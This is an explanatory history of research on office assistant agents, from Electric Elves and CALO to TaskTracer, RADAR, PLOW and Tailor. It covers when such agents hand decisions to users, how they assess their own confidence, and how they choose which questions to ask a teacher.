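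Scerri and colleagues also generated random problems with between 3 and 25 decision-makers. In 70% of them, the best plan transferred control more than once. When the penalty for delay grew very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and wait, and when it grew fast, to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then act. The penalty grew exponentially in these problems too, so the 70% does not indicate how often real offices need an elaborate plan.

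### A plan for every situation

A plan that suited a user at a desk could be wrong once that user got into a car, so the researchers had Friday choose its actions with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the situations an agent may be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the rewards and penalties along the way. A standard algorithm then finds the action in each situation with the highest expected total reward, minus penalties.

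The model for a single meeting had 2,800 situations, each combining facts such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend. Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting instructions. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the start, Friday asks what to do. At the start time it waits, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. If the user answers or moves in the meantime, Friday follows the instruction for the new situation.

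The penalties in the model addressed the earlier failures. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so Friday would ask before cancelling. The penalty for rescheduling depended on the number of participants and the length of the delay, and the model ruled out a fourth postponement. One long delay therefore scored better than a series of short ones. Contacting the user also carried a penalty, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation.

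Scerri and colleagues varied these costs and counted the situations in which Friday should ask the user, according to the model. The number rose and then fell as the cost of rescheduling increased. The user's judgment is most valuable between the extremes, because Friday can safely postpone the meeting by itself when the cost is low and safely rule out postponing when it is very high.

Giving more weight to colleagues' time produced the same rise and fall, but at the highest weights Friday acted even though its decisions were poor, because the risk of a slow reply was too great. Under Chow's rule, which assumes a prompt answer, a larger penalty for error always strengthens the case for asking. Higher stakes can have the opposite effect when other people are waiting, because they also make the lack of a reply more harmful.

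The MDP was unnecessary for the auctions. The meetings were alike and bids came in at a fairly consistent pace, so the researchers could replace it with three lines of code that asked the group's leader and then acted. On the records of three past auctions, the simple version closed the bidding at about the same time as the MDP. A fixed plan can be good enough when reply times and the harm from waiting vary little from case to case.

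### Seven months in use

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 and others more than 250. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually decided at least half of the delays themselves. Group members sent very few emails to announce delays. The agents chose the speaker themselves in five of seven auctions, and people stepped in for the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

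Scerri and colleagues report that the agents repeated none of the four serious failures after the new model replaced the decision trees. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. These results are encouraging, but the people who built the system were also among its users, and they relied largely on their own experience to judge it. They acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one available.

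The model also cannot detect a wrong reply, because it assumes every reply is correct. If a user promises to arrive in 15 minutes, Friday plans for that. The model also depends on the designers' estimates of reply times and costs. Small changes in most of these values had little effect on Friday's behavior, but changes in the value of holding a meeting without the user sometimes altered it sharply.

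### Poor sensing and rules that users could set

Friday had to infer from its user's location whether the user would attend. A person who is away from the department shortly before a meeting will probably be late, but location is a rough guide to intentions. The agents were often uncertain about location too. An MDP assumes that the agent knows which situation it is in. If Friday infers that its user is in the office when the user is already on the way to the meeting, it follows the instructions for the wrong situation.

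A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. The agent assigns a probability to each situation it might be in and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. If there is a 70% chance that the user is on the way and a 30% chance that the user has forgotten the meeting, the agent can choose an action that does reasonably well in both cases. The calculation is much harder because the agent has to plan for every mixture of probabilities instead of a fixed list of situations.

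Better sensing would reduce the need for questions, but it also has drawbacks. Users felt that they had less privacy because their agents monitored their location and posted it on a web page. Some also changed their habits to suit the software, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case the agent decided that they were late and postponed the meeting.

Users sometimes had knowledge that was missing from the model, such as that they would always answer a question in their office. Most could not express this as a probability or a reward, so the researchers built a tool that let them forbid or require particular situations or actions as hard constraints. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Another possible rule was that if the agent had already told the other participants whether its user would attend, it had to ask the user five minutes before the meeting.

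The algorithm first avoided everything the user had forbidden, then met as many of the requirements as possible, and only then compared the expected utility of the remaining plans. It also ruled out any action that could lead to a situation in which every option was forbidden. When constraints conflicted, the agent could detect the conflict and tell the user.

In a test on a version of the meeting model with 2,760 situations, ten constraints collected from all the users eliminated 1,180 situations and cut the time needed to calculate a plan by 28%. But no single user was able or willing to supply ten, and even the full set left many choices open, so the constraints could not replace the model.

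Constraints guarantee what the agent does but not that a person will answer, so if a user forbids Friday to act alone and then doesn't reply, the original problem returns. Such a rule is therefore safest when users know they will reply, as with the user who always answers in the office.

### Travel Elves and later work

A separate application, the Travel Elves, monitored people's travel and eventually went into use at DARPA. *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that "things did not go exactly as planned" there. Chalupsky and colleagues had already named frequent changes to online sources as a challenge for agents that depend on them. If a changed web page gives an agent the wrong arrival time for a flight, the agent may have no reason to ask anyone. In that case, a better plan for handling unanswered questions would not help.

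*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended the work on transferring control to a group of many drones and a few people. Each decision had its own piece of software, which moved around the group to get a person's input or made the decision itself. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes Tambe's work on adjustable autonomy with Karen Myers of SRI. Tambe and Myers both later contributed to the task and calendar manager of CALO, a much larger office assistant.

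## The CALO office assistant and its limited knowledge of itself

The designers of Electric Elves worked out in advance when its agents should ask about a meeting. DARPA wanted the next generation of assistants to cope with situations nobody had prepared them for. The mission statement in DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* calls for systems that can "reflect on their experience, and respond robustly to surprise".

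The program, PAL, ran from 2003 to 2008 and paid for two projects. SRI International, a research institute in California, led CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). Carnegie Mellon University built RADAR (Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning), which helped people deal with large amounts of email. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the effort cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Computerworld's *The cognitive personal assistant* reported that RADAR began in May 2003 with $7 million for its first year.

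In *Beyond Science Fiction* (2004), PAL's manager, David Gunning, imagined a commander telling an assistant to watch for enemy activity on the left flank. The assistant would work out for itself where the flank was and which areas to monitor. Only as a last resort would it ask the commander a question, such as whether "activity" meant any vehicle movement or only coordinated maneuvers by a whole unit. It would not interrupt while the commander was talking.

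An assistant can follow that rule only if it recognizes when its own reasoning is no longer enough. Yet in the same talk Gunning listed five topics that the two projects did not fully cover, including how a system can reason about itself when it encounters something new. Gunning asked, "How does it know what it doesn't know?" and invited the audience to bring ideas.

### What CALO could check about its own work

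PExA (Project Execution Assistant) was the part of CALO that managed tasks and time. Users delegated jobs to it, such as scheduling a meeting, arranging a client's visit or claiming expenses. The 2006 version changed real calendars and sent real email, but only simulated purchases and conference registrations.

When a user assigned a job, a component called the Task Manager checked whether it was feasible alongside the user's other commitments. The Task Manager had a library of procedures, often with several ways to carry out a step, so it calculated a lower and an upper bound on the resources a job would need. No combination of the known methods would work with less than the lower bound, while any combination would work with at least the upper bound. Suppose the known ways of attending a conference cost between $600 and $1,400. A user with $500 left for travel can't go, one with $1,500 can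 go by any method, and one with $900 can go if the assistant chooses its methods carefully. If money was short, PExA told the user and suggested remedies, such as applying for a travel grant or postponing the purchase of a laptop.

A feasible job can still fail, so the Execution Monitor and Predictor estimated the chance of success during the work. It used a probabilistic model of each procedure that included how likely each step was to succeed and how long it might take. As the Task Manager reported that steps had started, finished or failed, the monitor updated its estimate of where the process stood. It sent a warning when the probability of success fell below a threshold or the job seemed likely to miss its deadline.

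In a calculation like this, the chance of success falls as time passes without confirmation. Suppose a conference fee is due in three weeks, and the procurement office pays 50% of such requests in the first week, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. The chance of success starts at 90%. It falls to 40/50, or 80%, if no confirmation has come after one week, and to 10/20, or 50%, after two. With a threshold of 60%, the monitor would issue its warning after the second week, with a week left to act. In a scenario the developers wrote to illustrate the system, PExA responds to a late prepayment by proposing that the user pay by credit card, and goes ahead when she agrees.

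The monitor's estimate is a form of self-assessment, but it measures a plan's progress without checking whether the plan's contents are correct. If a procedure sends payment requests to an office that closed last year, the monitor will eventually warn that the payment is late, but it can't identify the outdated address as the cause. If PExA registers its user for the wrong workshop and every step finishes normally, the estimate stays high.

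PExA also recorded the tasks it was performing, the procedures it was applying and the decisions it had made. An explanation component used these records to answer questions, such as why a task was unfinished. In one example, a purchase of office equipment is waiting for approval, and the explanation is that the user had told PExA to get two approvals for anything over $2,500. The user can then ask when PExA learned to do this. Tracing an action back to its origin can help a person catch a mistaken instruction, but only if the person is suspicious enough to ask. The records don't show how likely an instruction is to be right.

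Fixed rules largely determined when PExA consulted its user before acting. Programmers wrote procedures that had the Task Manager ask for input at certain points, and users could add their own conditions, as they could in Electric Elves. One user might require PExA to get permission before scheduling a meeting after 5:00, and another might insist on choosing all flights. These rules don't take into account how sure the system is. Under the flight rule, an assistant would have to ask even about a flight it had already booked 30 times. It could also make a decision it had never faced before without asking, if no rule covered it.

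PTIME, the scheduling component, chose the options it showed users partly to learn their preferences. For each meeting request, it tried to offer a few candidate schedules that were all reasonable but differed enough for the user's choice to be informative. For instance, one might break up a free afternoon and another might move an existing meeting. The user had to pick a time anyway, so the learning required no extra interruption. Even so, informal studies showed that users had little tolerance for the bad suggestions PTIME was likely to make early on, so the developers added a tool that let users state their preferences at the outset.

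In 2007, midway through the program, the developers acknowledged that they had engineered in advance all the ways PExA took the initiative. For the project's last two years, they planned an assistant that would decide when to step in by reasoning more generally about its own capabilities and its user's aims, which was close to what DARPA had asked for.

### A predictor that stayed silent when unsure

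TaskTracer, a desktop system at Oregon State University that received PAL money through CALO, relied more on statistical confidence. Office workers switch tasks many times a day, and TaskTracer grouped the documents, web pages and messages for each task. Users had to declare what they were working on, but they often forgot, especially after an interruption such as a phone call. Thomas Dietterich's group therefore built TaskPredictor, which inferred the task from evidence such as the words in window titles, file paths and web addresses.

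Stumpf, Bao and colleagues, in *Predicting User Tasks*, tested an early version on three months of one team member's work, which covered 81 tasks. After the researchers removed uninformative events such as blank web pages, the program was right 60% of the time if it made a prediction whenever the user moved to a new window or document. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.9, it made predictions in about half the cases and was right in 85% of those. In 100 cases, abstention would reduce the errors from 40 to about 8 and the correct predictions from 60 to about 42. The program would therefore have been right in only about a third of the cases it skipped, so its confidence helped separate easy cases from hard ones.

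A cut-off on this kind of confidence does not reliably catch unfamiliar documents. *A hybrid learning system for recognizing user tasks* addressed this by using one model to decide whether to make a prediction and another to make it, according to the paper's 2006 abstract. The first model, a naive Bayes classifier, estimates how probable an item's features X are, given all the user's tasks:

P(X) = Σ P(task) P(X | task),

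where the sum runs over the tasks. If P(X) is above a threshold, the second model, a support vector machine, chooses the task. Otherwise the program makes no prediction. Dietterich, Herlocker and Stumpf (2007), in *TaskTracer*, explain that a low P(X) marks an item as unfamiliar. This is a case of novelty rejection.

The group put this predictor into TaskTracer in 2006. It raised an alarm whenever a sufficiently confident prediction differed from the task the user had declared. Shen, Li and Dietterich (2007), in *Real-Time Detection of Task Switches of Desktop Users*, write that the predictor was fairly accurate but "unusable in practice" because it produced far too many false alarms. One reason is that people change windows much more often than they change tasks. Suppose a user goes through 400 windows in a day and changes task 10 times. A predictor that is wrong about 5% of the windows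 makes 20 mistakes, which could mean two false alarms for every real change.

The remedy was to consider about ten recent windows together. In the best of the three methods Shen and colleagues tried, the program compares two explanations, one in which the user stayed on a single task and one in which the user changed task once. Each window adds −log p to an explanation's penalty, where p is the probability that the window belongs to the task assigned to it, and a change of task adds a fixed amount. The program alerts the user only if the explanation with a change has the lower penalty by more than a set margin.

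In an example with four windows, two possible tasks and a penalty of 1 for changing task, each explanation gets a score, and a lower score is better. If the probabilities that the windows belong to task A are 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, staying on A scores 1.9 and the best explanation with one change scores 3.7, so the program raises no alarm. The earlier version might have raised one at the second window. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, staying on A scores 4.1, while changing to task B after the second window scores only 1.5.

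On data from four users, this method could raise the share of correct alerts by more than 15% over the earlier method. It did better than the other two methods at settings that caught fewer than 40% of the real changes. Waiting for more windows also delays the alert, so it may arrive when the user is already absorbed in the new task.

Even a quick reply could be hard for the program to use. Stumpf and colleagues observe that users can often say which task they are not working on without naming the right one. The researchers had not settled what the program should learn from such an answer.

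Keiser and Dietterich (2009), in *Evaluating Online Text Classification Algorithms for Email Prediction in TaskTracer*, tested six methods for assigning incoming email to projects, using almost 21,000 of Dietterich's own messages in 380 categories. The best method could label 72% of the messages with 90% accuracy. It would therefore label about 15,000 messages, get about 1,500 of them wrong, and leave about 6,000 for the user. They could find the confidence cut-off for 90% accuracy after seeing the results, so a program that had to set its cut-off in advance might do worse.

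The email predictor already in use also repeated its errors. It sometimes had what Keiser and Dietterich call a "favorite class of the day", to which it kept assigning messages even while the user corrected it. The most accurate of the six methods was also good at avoiding repeated errors. It stores an estimate of the uncertainty in each learned weight, and after a mistake it changes the more uncertain weights more.

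A related CALO program recognized office procedures, such as filing a travel claim, from a user's actions. *Activity Recognition in TaskTracer and CALO* (Dietterich, Keiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that in an experiment with four participants, 91.3% of the program's predictions were correct and it caught 66.7% of what it should have recognized. It did poorly at the first step of a new procedure, when it had little evidence of what the user was starting. The researchers suggested that it might have to wait for several actions before making a prediction.

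### What the yearly tests scored

PAL's teams had to produce a working prototype every year and have it tested. Evaluators asked CALO questions and compared its results with and without what it had learned in use. This comparison measured how much learning improved the answers, but not whether CALO could tell its good answers from its bad ones. If a test counts only correct answers, a system that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly gets the same score whether it answers the other 30 incorrectly or declines to answer them.

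RADAR's tests measured a person and the software together. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which each participant filled in for an absent conference planner. A four-day conference had lost most of its rooms for a day and a half, and the participant had two hours to repair the plan. The test included 107 email messages, 42 of them irrelevant. Participants used ordinary office software, RADAR without learning, or a version of RADAR that junior project members had already trained through normal use.

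The score ran from 0 to 1. The schedule counted for two-thirds, with deductions for the costs of the new plan. Updates to the website and a briefing for the conference chair counted for one-sixth each.

| Tools | Participants | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office software | 29 | 0.507 |
| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.534 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.633 |

Learning accounted for 0.099 of the total improvement of 0.126 (p < 0.0001). The evidence that RADAR helped without learning is weaker (p < 0.088), and it depends on a comparison with ordinary software that the researchers had tested several months earlier. *RADAR* (Freed, Carbonell and colleagues, 2008) reports that in later tests, people using RADAR with learning also did better than people who had a human assistant. Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2008), in *The design and evaluation of user interfaces*, found that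 novices scored 37% higher with RADAR's help. They say that a policy of keeping the user in control limited the harm from RADAR's mistakes.

RADAR did have a component that looked for gaps in its own knowledge. The scheduler began with only default ranges for many facts about the conference, and this component asked for the specific values that would improve the schedule. For example, if a room might hold between 40 and 100 people, its exact capacity would matter for a talk with an audience of 70 but not for one with an audience of 30.

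Much of the gain from learning came from better schedules, so these questions may well have helped. But two other learning components also contributed to the schedule. One sorted email by task, and the other learned which people would give up their reserved rooms. Steinfeld and colleagues considered it unrealistic to repeat the whole study with each component switched off in turn. The score also left out the time people spent answering RADAR's questions during training.

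Only 28% of participants wrote a briefing when RADAR's learning was on, compared with 56% when it was off. Steinfeld and colleagues think this was probably because of how participants chose to divide their time, rather than a software failure. A survey asked participants how confident they were in their own work and whether they could trust the software, but RADAR did not have to estimate its own reliability.

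Evaluators could have tested self-assessment directly, for example by withholding the capacities of 20 rooms, only five of which affected the best schedule, and counting how many of those five and how many of the other 15 RADAR asked about. RADAR's score had no such component, and CALO's comparison measured the effect of learning. The closest to a separate measure was TaskTracer's accuracy at different levels of coverage, because a program can do well on that only if it abstains in the right cases. By 2007, PExA's developers had informally tested parts of it, and 15 people had used early prototypes for a week, but the developers had not yet evaluated the whole system, which included the feasibility check and the monitor.

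### Siri and military software

SRI used its work on virtual assistants to create Siri, which became an independent company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010 and made Siri a feature of the iPhone 4S in 2011. SRI does not say which parts of CALO went into Siri, so this history does not show that Siri included the feasibility check, the monitor or the records used for explanation.

PAL also built an assistant for Command Post of the Future, software that the US Army and Marine Corps were using in Iraq. Robinson, in *Virtual Assistant Era Looms*, reports that the assistant was meant to help staff prepare daily briefings by learning which sources they used, how they filtered the information and what format they wanted. PAL was also working on prototypes for US Strategic Command, an Army website for company commanders and the Air Force's planning of air missions. Robinson describes these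 systems as learning people's routines and does not mention any that would estimate its own chance of error. The briefing assistant may not have needed to, since staff who read a briefing before presenting it could correct the mistakes.

TaskTracer's classifiers, whose confidence scores let them abstain, had a clearer route to outside users. Keiser and Dietterich planned to put three of them, including the most accurate, in a version of TaskTracer for public release in 2009.

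## PLOW, Tailor and SRI's question catalog: choosing what to ask a teacher

Programmers wrote CALO's first procedures, but they could not know how every office arranges a visit or approves a purchase. So the project also built systems that learned procedures from users. In one approach, learning from demonstration, a program learns a task from recordings of a person doing it.

Rosie, the Soar robot, discovered gaps in its knowledge when it got stuck while acting. A program that watches somebody else work doesn't get stuck, because the person completes every step. Suppose a manager shows an assistant how to arrange a client's visit by reserving Room 4, ordering lunch and emailing the visitor's name to the front desk. The assistant could repeat these steps exactly but would not know whether the manager chose Room 4 for its size or its projector, whether every visitor gets lunch, or what to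 do if the room is taken.

### Teaching PLOW with a commentary

PLOW (Procedure Learning on the Web) came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and the University of Rochester. It learned tasks in a web browser, usually from one demonstration, while the teacher described each step aloud or by typing. In *Demonstration of PLOW*, Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007) explain that a single demonstration is incomplete because the teacher performs only the steps the current situation requires and does not reveal the decisions behind them. The teacher's description supplies some of this missing information.

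*One-Shot Procedure Learning from Instruction and Observation* (Jung, Allen and colleagues, 2006) describes how PLOW combines a teacher's words and actions. When the teacher says "click the search button", PLOW records a step for choosing a button associated with searching. It then waits for an action that could carry out this step, and links the teacher's click to it. PLOW has a list of the legal actions for each type of step, so it detects a mismatch if the teacher describes selecting a link but then fills in a form.

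The words also help PLOW apply the procedure to new cases. The button will probably have a different internal label on the next visit to the page, so PLOW looks for an object that fits the description. In a lesson on buying a book, the teacher enters the author's name on a purchase form and again on Amazon's search page. PLOW infers from the commentary that both fields hold the same book's author. Without the commentary, it would need many examples to learn this. Other phrases mark the start of a subtask or introduce a condition with "if". After one lesson, PLOW could complete the purchase for other books almost flawlessly.

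PLOW also asks its teacher questions. In one session, a teacher shows it how to find a researcher's publications on Google Scholar. The teacher types a name into the search form, explains that the author's name goes there, and selects the table of results. PLOW displays the extracted data and asks the teacher to check it. The teacher approves, then highlights the title of one article. PLOW tries to find the other titles but gets them wrong, so the teacher highlights a second title and PLOW tries again. When the teacher clicks through to the next page, PLOW asks when it should stop searching, and the teacher requests thirty results. For practice, PLOW then asks for an author's name and runs the whole procedure successfully.

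PLOW can tell by itself that it needs to ask when to stop. The teacher's remark about getting more results indicates a loop, which needs an end, and the demonstration has not supplied one. PLOW could not tell by itself that the titles were wrong, because it had a rule for finding titles and no evidence against it. The teacher could correct the rule only because PLOW displayed its results. Rosie's designers used a similar remedy when they had it state its guesses about a goal in plain English.

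### Two tests of PLOW

Independent evaluators compared PLOW with three other learning systems from the CALO project. Sixteen people received training on all four and then got ten new problems, ranging from slight variations on the training problems to substantially new ones. They chose which problems to work on and which system to use. The evaluators ran the resulting procedures with different inputs and scored them out of 4, using criteria the developers had not seen. PLOW's procedures had the highest average score, and the participants chose PLOW in more than half of the 55 trials.

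The participants chose which system to use for each problem, so they may have given PLOW problems that suited it. Their preference for PLOW is probably the firmer result, since an even split would have given each system a quarter of the trials. The test also does not separate the effect of PLOW's questions from that of the commentary, which supplied most of the information in the sessions the developers describe.

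In *Learning Collaborative Tasks on Textual User Interfaces* (2010), Blaylock, de Beaumont and colleagues adapted PLOW to the text-based system that US military hospitals used for booking appointments. Booking is hard to automate completely because the available times depend on the patient's doctor and the type of appointment, and the caller has to agree to one of them. The researchers therefore let a teacher assign steps to a person. If the teacher says "Let me choose an appointment", the finished procedure runs until it has the list of times, waits for the user to pick one, and then completes the booking. The teacher chooses in advance where PLOW defers to a person, so PLOW doesn't have to work out when its own judgment is inadequate.

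Two Navy corpsmen with no programming experience took part in the test. After four hours of training, each had four hours to teach PLOW three tasks, such as finding a patient's phone number. Both finished in less than two hours, and all their procedures were correct.

The corpsmen then handled simulated phone calls, and 20 calls per corpsman counted toward the results under each condition. Calls took an average of 8.7 seconds longer with the procedures the corpsmen had taught than with the ordinary booking system. With procedures the researchers had taught, calls still took 6.0 seconds longer, so better teaching would have saved only about 2.7 seconds per call. Blaylock and colleagues attribute much of the delay to a slow network and to pauses in which PLOW checked whether the screen had finished updating.

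### Tailor's changes from a single sentence

Tailor, developed by Jim Blythe at the Information Sciences Institute for CALO, let users correct an existing procedure by typing a sentence. Blythe's paper *Tailor* gives the example of an assistant that always requests authorization before buying a laptop, although the user's organization requires it only for expensive ones. The procedure is complete and works, so it gives the assistant no sign of a mistake. The user notices the unnecessary request and types, "You don't need authorization when the cost is less than $2000".

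Tailor has to find the procedure that issues the request and add a condition about the cost. It searches for a chain of concepts that connects the user's words to the terms in the program. For instance, if the user forbids purchases when "the screen is less than 15 inches", the chain is that the item is a computer, a computer has a display, "screen" is another name for a display, and a display has a size that Tailor can compare with 15 inches.

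Tailor also checks how the change would affect other procedures. Suppose the authorization step produces a reference number that the order form requires. If Tailor made only that step optional, orders for cheap laptops would reach the form without a number. Tailor would warn the user and suggest a repair. It describes the current procedure and the proposed change in English, and applies the change once the user agrees.

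A sentence often has more than one possible match. Blythe writes that Tailor should then ask for more detail, but the version he describes lists the matches and lets the user choose, which works if the intended meaning is on the list. He also warns that programs leave many background assumptions unstated, so some changes may be impossible to make this way. A later version, CB-Tailor, gave users more guidance by finding similar procedures and suggesting steps to copy from them, according to *Case-based Reasoning for Procedure Learning by Instruction* (2008).

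### A catalog of questions

PLOW and Tailor relied mainly on the teacher to volunteer information. Melinda Gervasio and Karen Myers of SRI wanted the learner to take more of the initiative. *Question Asking to Inform Procedure Learning* proposes a catalog of questions, covering five subjects, that a program could ask the person who gave the demonstration. The table illustrates these subjects with invented questions, using the example of the manager who arranged a client's visit.

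| Subject | A possible question | What the answer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Function and causality | Why did you choose Room 4? | The purpose of a step, which helps the assistant find a substitute |
| Abstraction | Do you email the front desk about all visitors or only about clients? | How widely a step applies |
| Alternatives | What would you do if Room 4 were taken? | A branch that the demonstration did not show |
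| Limits of the learned knowledge | Are there visits for which this procedure would be wrong? | The cases that the assistant should leave to a person |
| The process of learning | Would a visit that lasts two days be a useful second example? | Advice on what to study next |

With a catalog, a program can look for gaps systematically by checking which kinds of information it has about each step of a procedure. The question about limits is especially useful for mistakes that the program can't detect, because the teacher can answer it by naming cases the program has never seen.

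A short procedure can produce dozens of questions, and most aren't worth a person's time. Gervasio and Myers therefore select questions by weighing how useful each answer might be against the burden on the teacher of giving it. The program also keeps an explicit record of what it has learned so far and of its learning goals, the things it still has to find out. Reasoning about this record is a form of metareasoning, which is a system's reasoning about its own reasoning or learning. *Goal-Directed Metacontrol for Integrated Procedure Learning*, to which both researchers contributed, applies learning goals to POIROT.

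The program also has to choose when to ask. If it asks during the demonstration, the teacher still remembers the details, but the question interrupts the work, and the next step might have answered it anyway. If it waits until the end, it can compare all its questions and drop those that later steps have answered, but the teacher may have forgotten why a particular step was necessary. As soon as the teacher moved to the next page, PLOW asked when to stop searching. This was probably the right time, since it could then collect the thirty results as part of the lesson.

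### Choosing questions for one minute of a teacher's time

The rule for single decisions compares the cost of a question with the expected cost of one error. A question about a procedure is different because its answer can prevent an error every time the procedure runs. One simple estimate of its value is

value = (chance that the answer changes the procedure) × (time saved per use) × (number of uses).

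Suppose the assistant expects to arrange 20 more visits and has four questions. The manager has one minute to answer them.

| Question | Chance that the answer changes the procedure | Minutes saved per visit if it does | Expected saving over 20 visits | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why Room 4? | 50% | 2 | 20 minutes | 40 seconds |
| How do you decide how much food to order? | 35% | 2 | 14 minutes | 25 seconds |
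| Does every visitor get lunch? | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| What if the front desk doesn't confirm? | 10% | 4 | 8 minutes | 20 seconds |

Every question would save far more time than it takes, so an assistant that considered them one at a time would ask all four, which would take 100 seconds when it has only a minute. An assistant that started with the most valuable question would ask about Room 4. That would use two-thirds of the minute and leave time for only one of the two shortest questions. The better of these is the one about who gets lunch, for a total saving of 30 minutes. Skipping Room 4 and asking the other three questions would take exactly a minute and save 32 minutes.

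The number of uses also matters. If the manager expected only one more visit, the question about the front desk would save an average of 24 seconds and take 20 to answer, so an error in the estimate could easily reverse the decision to ask.

These figures also depend on how the questions are related. If only this client gets lunch, the amount of food is irrelevant to later visits. The 35% in the table allows for this, because it combines a 50% chance that lunch is not a regular part of a visit with a 70% chance of a useful answer if it is. The assistant can do better by asking about lunch first and then deciding how to use the remaining 45 seconds. If every visitor gets lunch, the question about the amount of food is now worth 28 minutes, and there is also time for the one about the front desk. If not, the assistant should ask about Room 4. The expected saving is

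10 + 0.5 × (28 + 8) + 0.5 × 20 = 38 minutes,

compared with 32 for the best list that the assistant could draw up in advance.

### Learning which question to ask

desJardins, Gervasio and colleagues (2009), in *Question Asking to Inform Preference Learning*, applied the framework to a program that learns a person's preferences. The program assumes that the person ranks features by importance and compares two options on the most important feature that distinguishes them. Someone who puts price first, for example, takes the cheaper flight whatever the airline, and considers the airline only if the prices are equal.

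The value of a question to such a learner depends on what it has already observed. Suppose it knows that a traveler prefers low prices, early departures and a certain airline, but not how the traveler ranks them, so six rankings are possible. The traveler then picks a flight that is cheaper and earlier than the alternative but on a less favored airline. This rules out the airline as the top priority and leaves four rankings. Asking whether price matters more than departure time would leave two, whatever the answer. If the four are equally likely, asking whether price matters more than the airline would leave an average of 2.5. Asking whether the airline comes first would now be useless, though it was a reasonable question before the traveler chose.

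In the experiments, well-chosen questions generally improved learning. desJardins and colleagues stress that a designer has to understand how useful different types of information are to the learner in different contexts. A catalog that gives each type of question a fixed value would not account for context.

In *Learning to ask the right questions to help a learner learn*, Gervasio, Yeh and Myers (2011) had a program learn its strategy for asking questions. Their earlier strategies were static. The answers gave a learning program background knowledge that let it generalize from only a few examples, but the strategies did not deal well with questions that depend on one another, like the two about lunch. The learned strategies took these dependencies into account. Experiments supported the approach, and the strategies were efficient and varied with the context.

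To learn a strategy for choosing questions, an assistant needs evidence about which answers helped. An assistant with a single user may collect this evidence slowly, because each lesson reveals the value of only the questions the assistant asked. *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most*, a later paper, gets the evidence by simulation. A language model plays a learner who asks questions and receives answers, and each question is valued by how much it adds to the learner's exam score. This measures the benefit directly, but not how patient a human teacher would be.

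### How people receive a machine's questions

Measuring a question's burden by answering time ignores whether the teacher is willing to answer at all. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, report from their earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, particularly those they consider bad, and don't enjoy a constant stream of them. A poor question can therefore take up the teacher's time without giving the robot any information.

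They distinguish three types of question. In a label query, the robot performs the skill and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a new situation and asks the teacher to show what to do. In a feature query, it asks about an aspect of the task, such as whether it matters how it grasps an object.

To find out which types people use, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 participants learn four tasks from videos, each with two demonstrations. The tasks were simplified versions of everyday jobs, such as making a sandwich out of colored circles. Feature queries made up 82% of the participants' questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. Most questions (81%) could be answered with yes or no. Open requests, such as asking which values a feature can have, made up only 10% of the feature queries.

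In a second experiment, people taught skills to a humanoid robot called Simon that asked all three types of question. They found feature queries the smartest and label queries the easiest to answer, but an easy answer can be less informative. If the robot performs a long movement and the teacher says it was wrong, that answer doesn't identify which part to change. Some participants in the first experiment avoided this problem by asking about a single step. A feature query asks directly for the missing information, but the robot and the teacher need a common way to refer to the feature. Participants in the first experiment often did this by pointing or acting out the option they had in mind, and 62% of their questions involved physical interaction with the objects.

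The participants asked an average of about 41 questions in sessions of roughly 25 minutes. This doesn't show how many questions a robot should ask, because the experimenter required at least three per task and was there to answer them. Busy teachers would probably tolerate fewer. The preference for yes-or-no questions is more useful to a designer. If an assistant can guess the likely reason a manager chose Room 4, it could ask whether the room was necessary for its projector, which takes less effort to answer than an open question about the choice.

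Later work on robots also took the teacher's uncertainty into account when choosing questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a method that weighs how much the robot would learn from a question against how hard the person would find it to answer. The method also determines when further questions would be redundant or not worth the effort. In simulations and a user study, it produced easier questions, and the robot learned people's preferences faster.

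### The version the Army used

The Army began fielding PAL's task learning in the summer of 2010 as part of Command Post of the Future, where routine work often took many clicks. An earlier prototype combined learning from demonstration with learning from instruction. In *From Geek to Sleek*, Spaulding, Blythe and colleagues (2009) found that this combination let the system do more and improved users' experience, but that users needed help understanding and editing long procedures.

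*Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) describes the version that went into use. Its learning component, LAPDOG, records a user's actions and generalizes them into a procedure by replacing specific items with variables and repeated actions with loops. The developers had not designed LAPDOG to learn from a single example, but it was mainly used that way because users were generally unwilling to give more than one.

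Gervasio and Myers both worked on this system, but its learner, LAPDOG, does not ask the demonstrator questions. When a demonstration has several possible interpretations, LAPDOG chooses among them by fixed preferences. For example, these favor information from more recent actions, and a loop rather than a plain sequence of steps. If an officer copies a unit's name into a message, and the name appears in both a report from a minute ago and one from an hour ago, LAPDOG would link the message to the newer report. That is usually a sensible guess, but if the officer meant the older report, LAPDOG cannot detect this.

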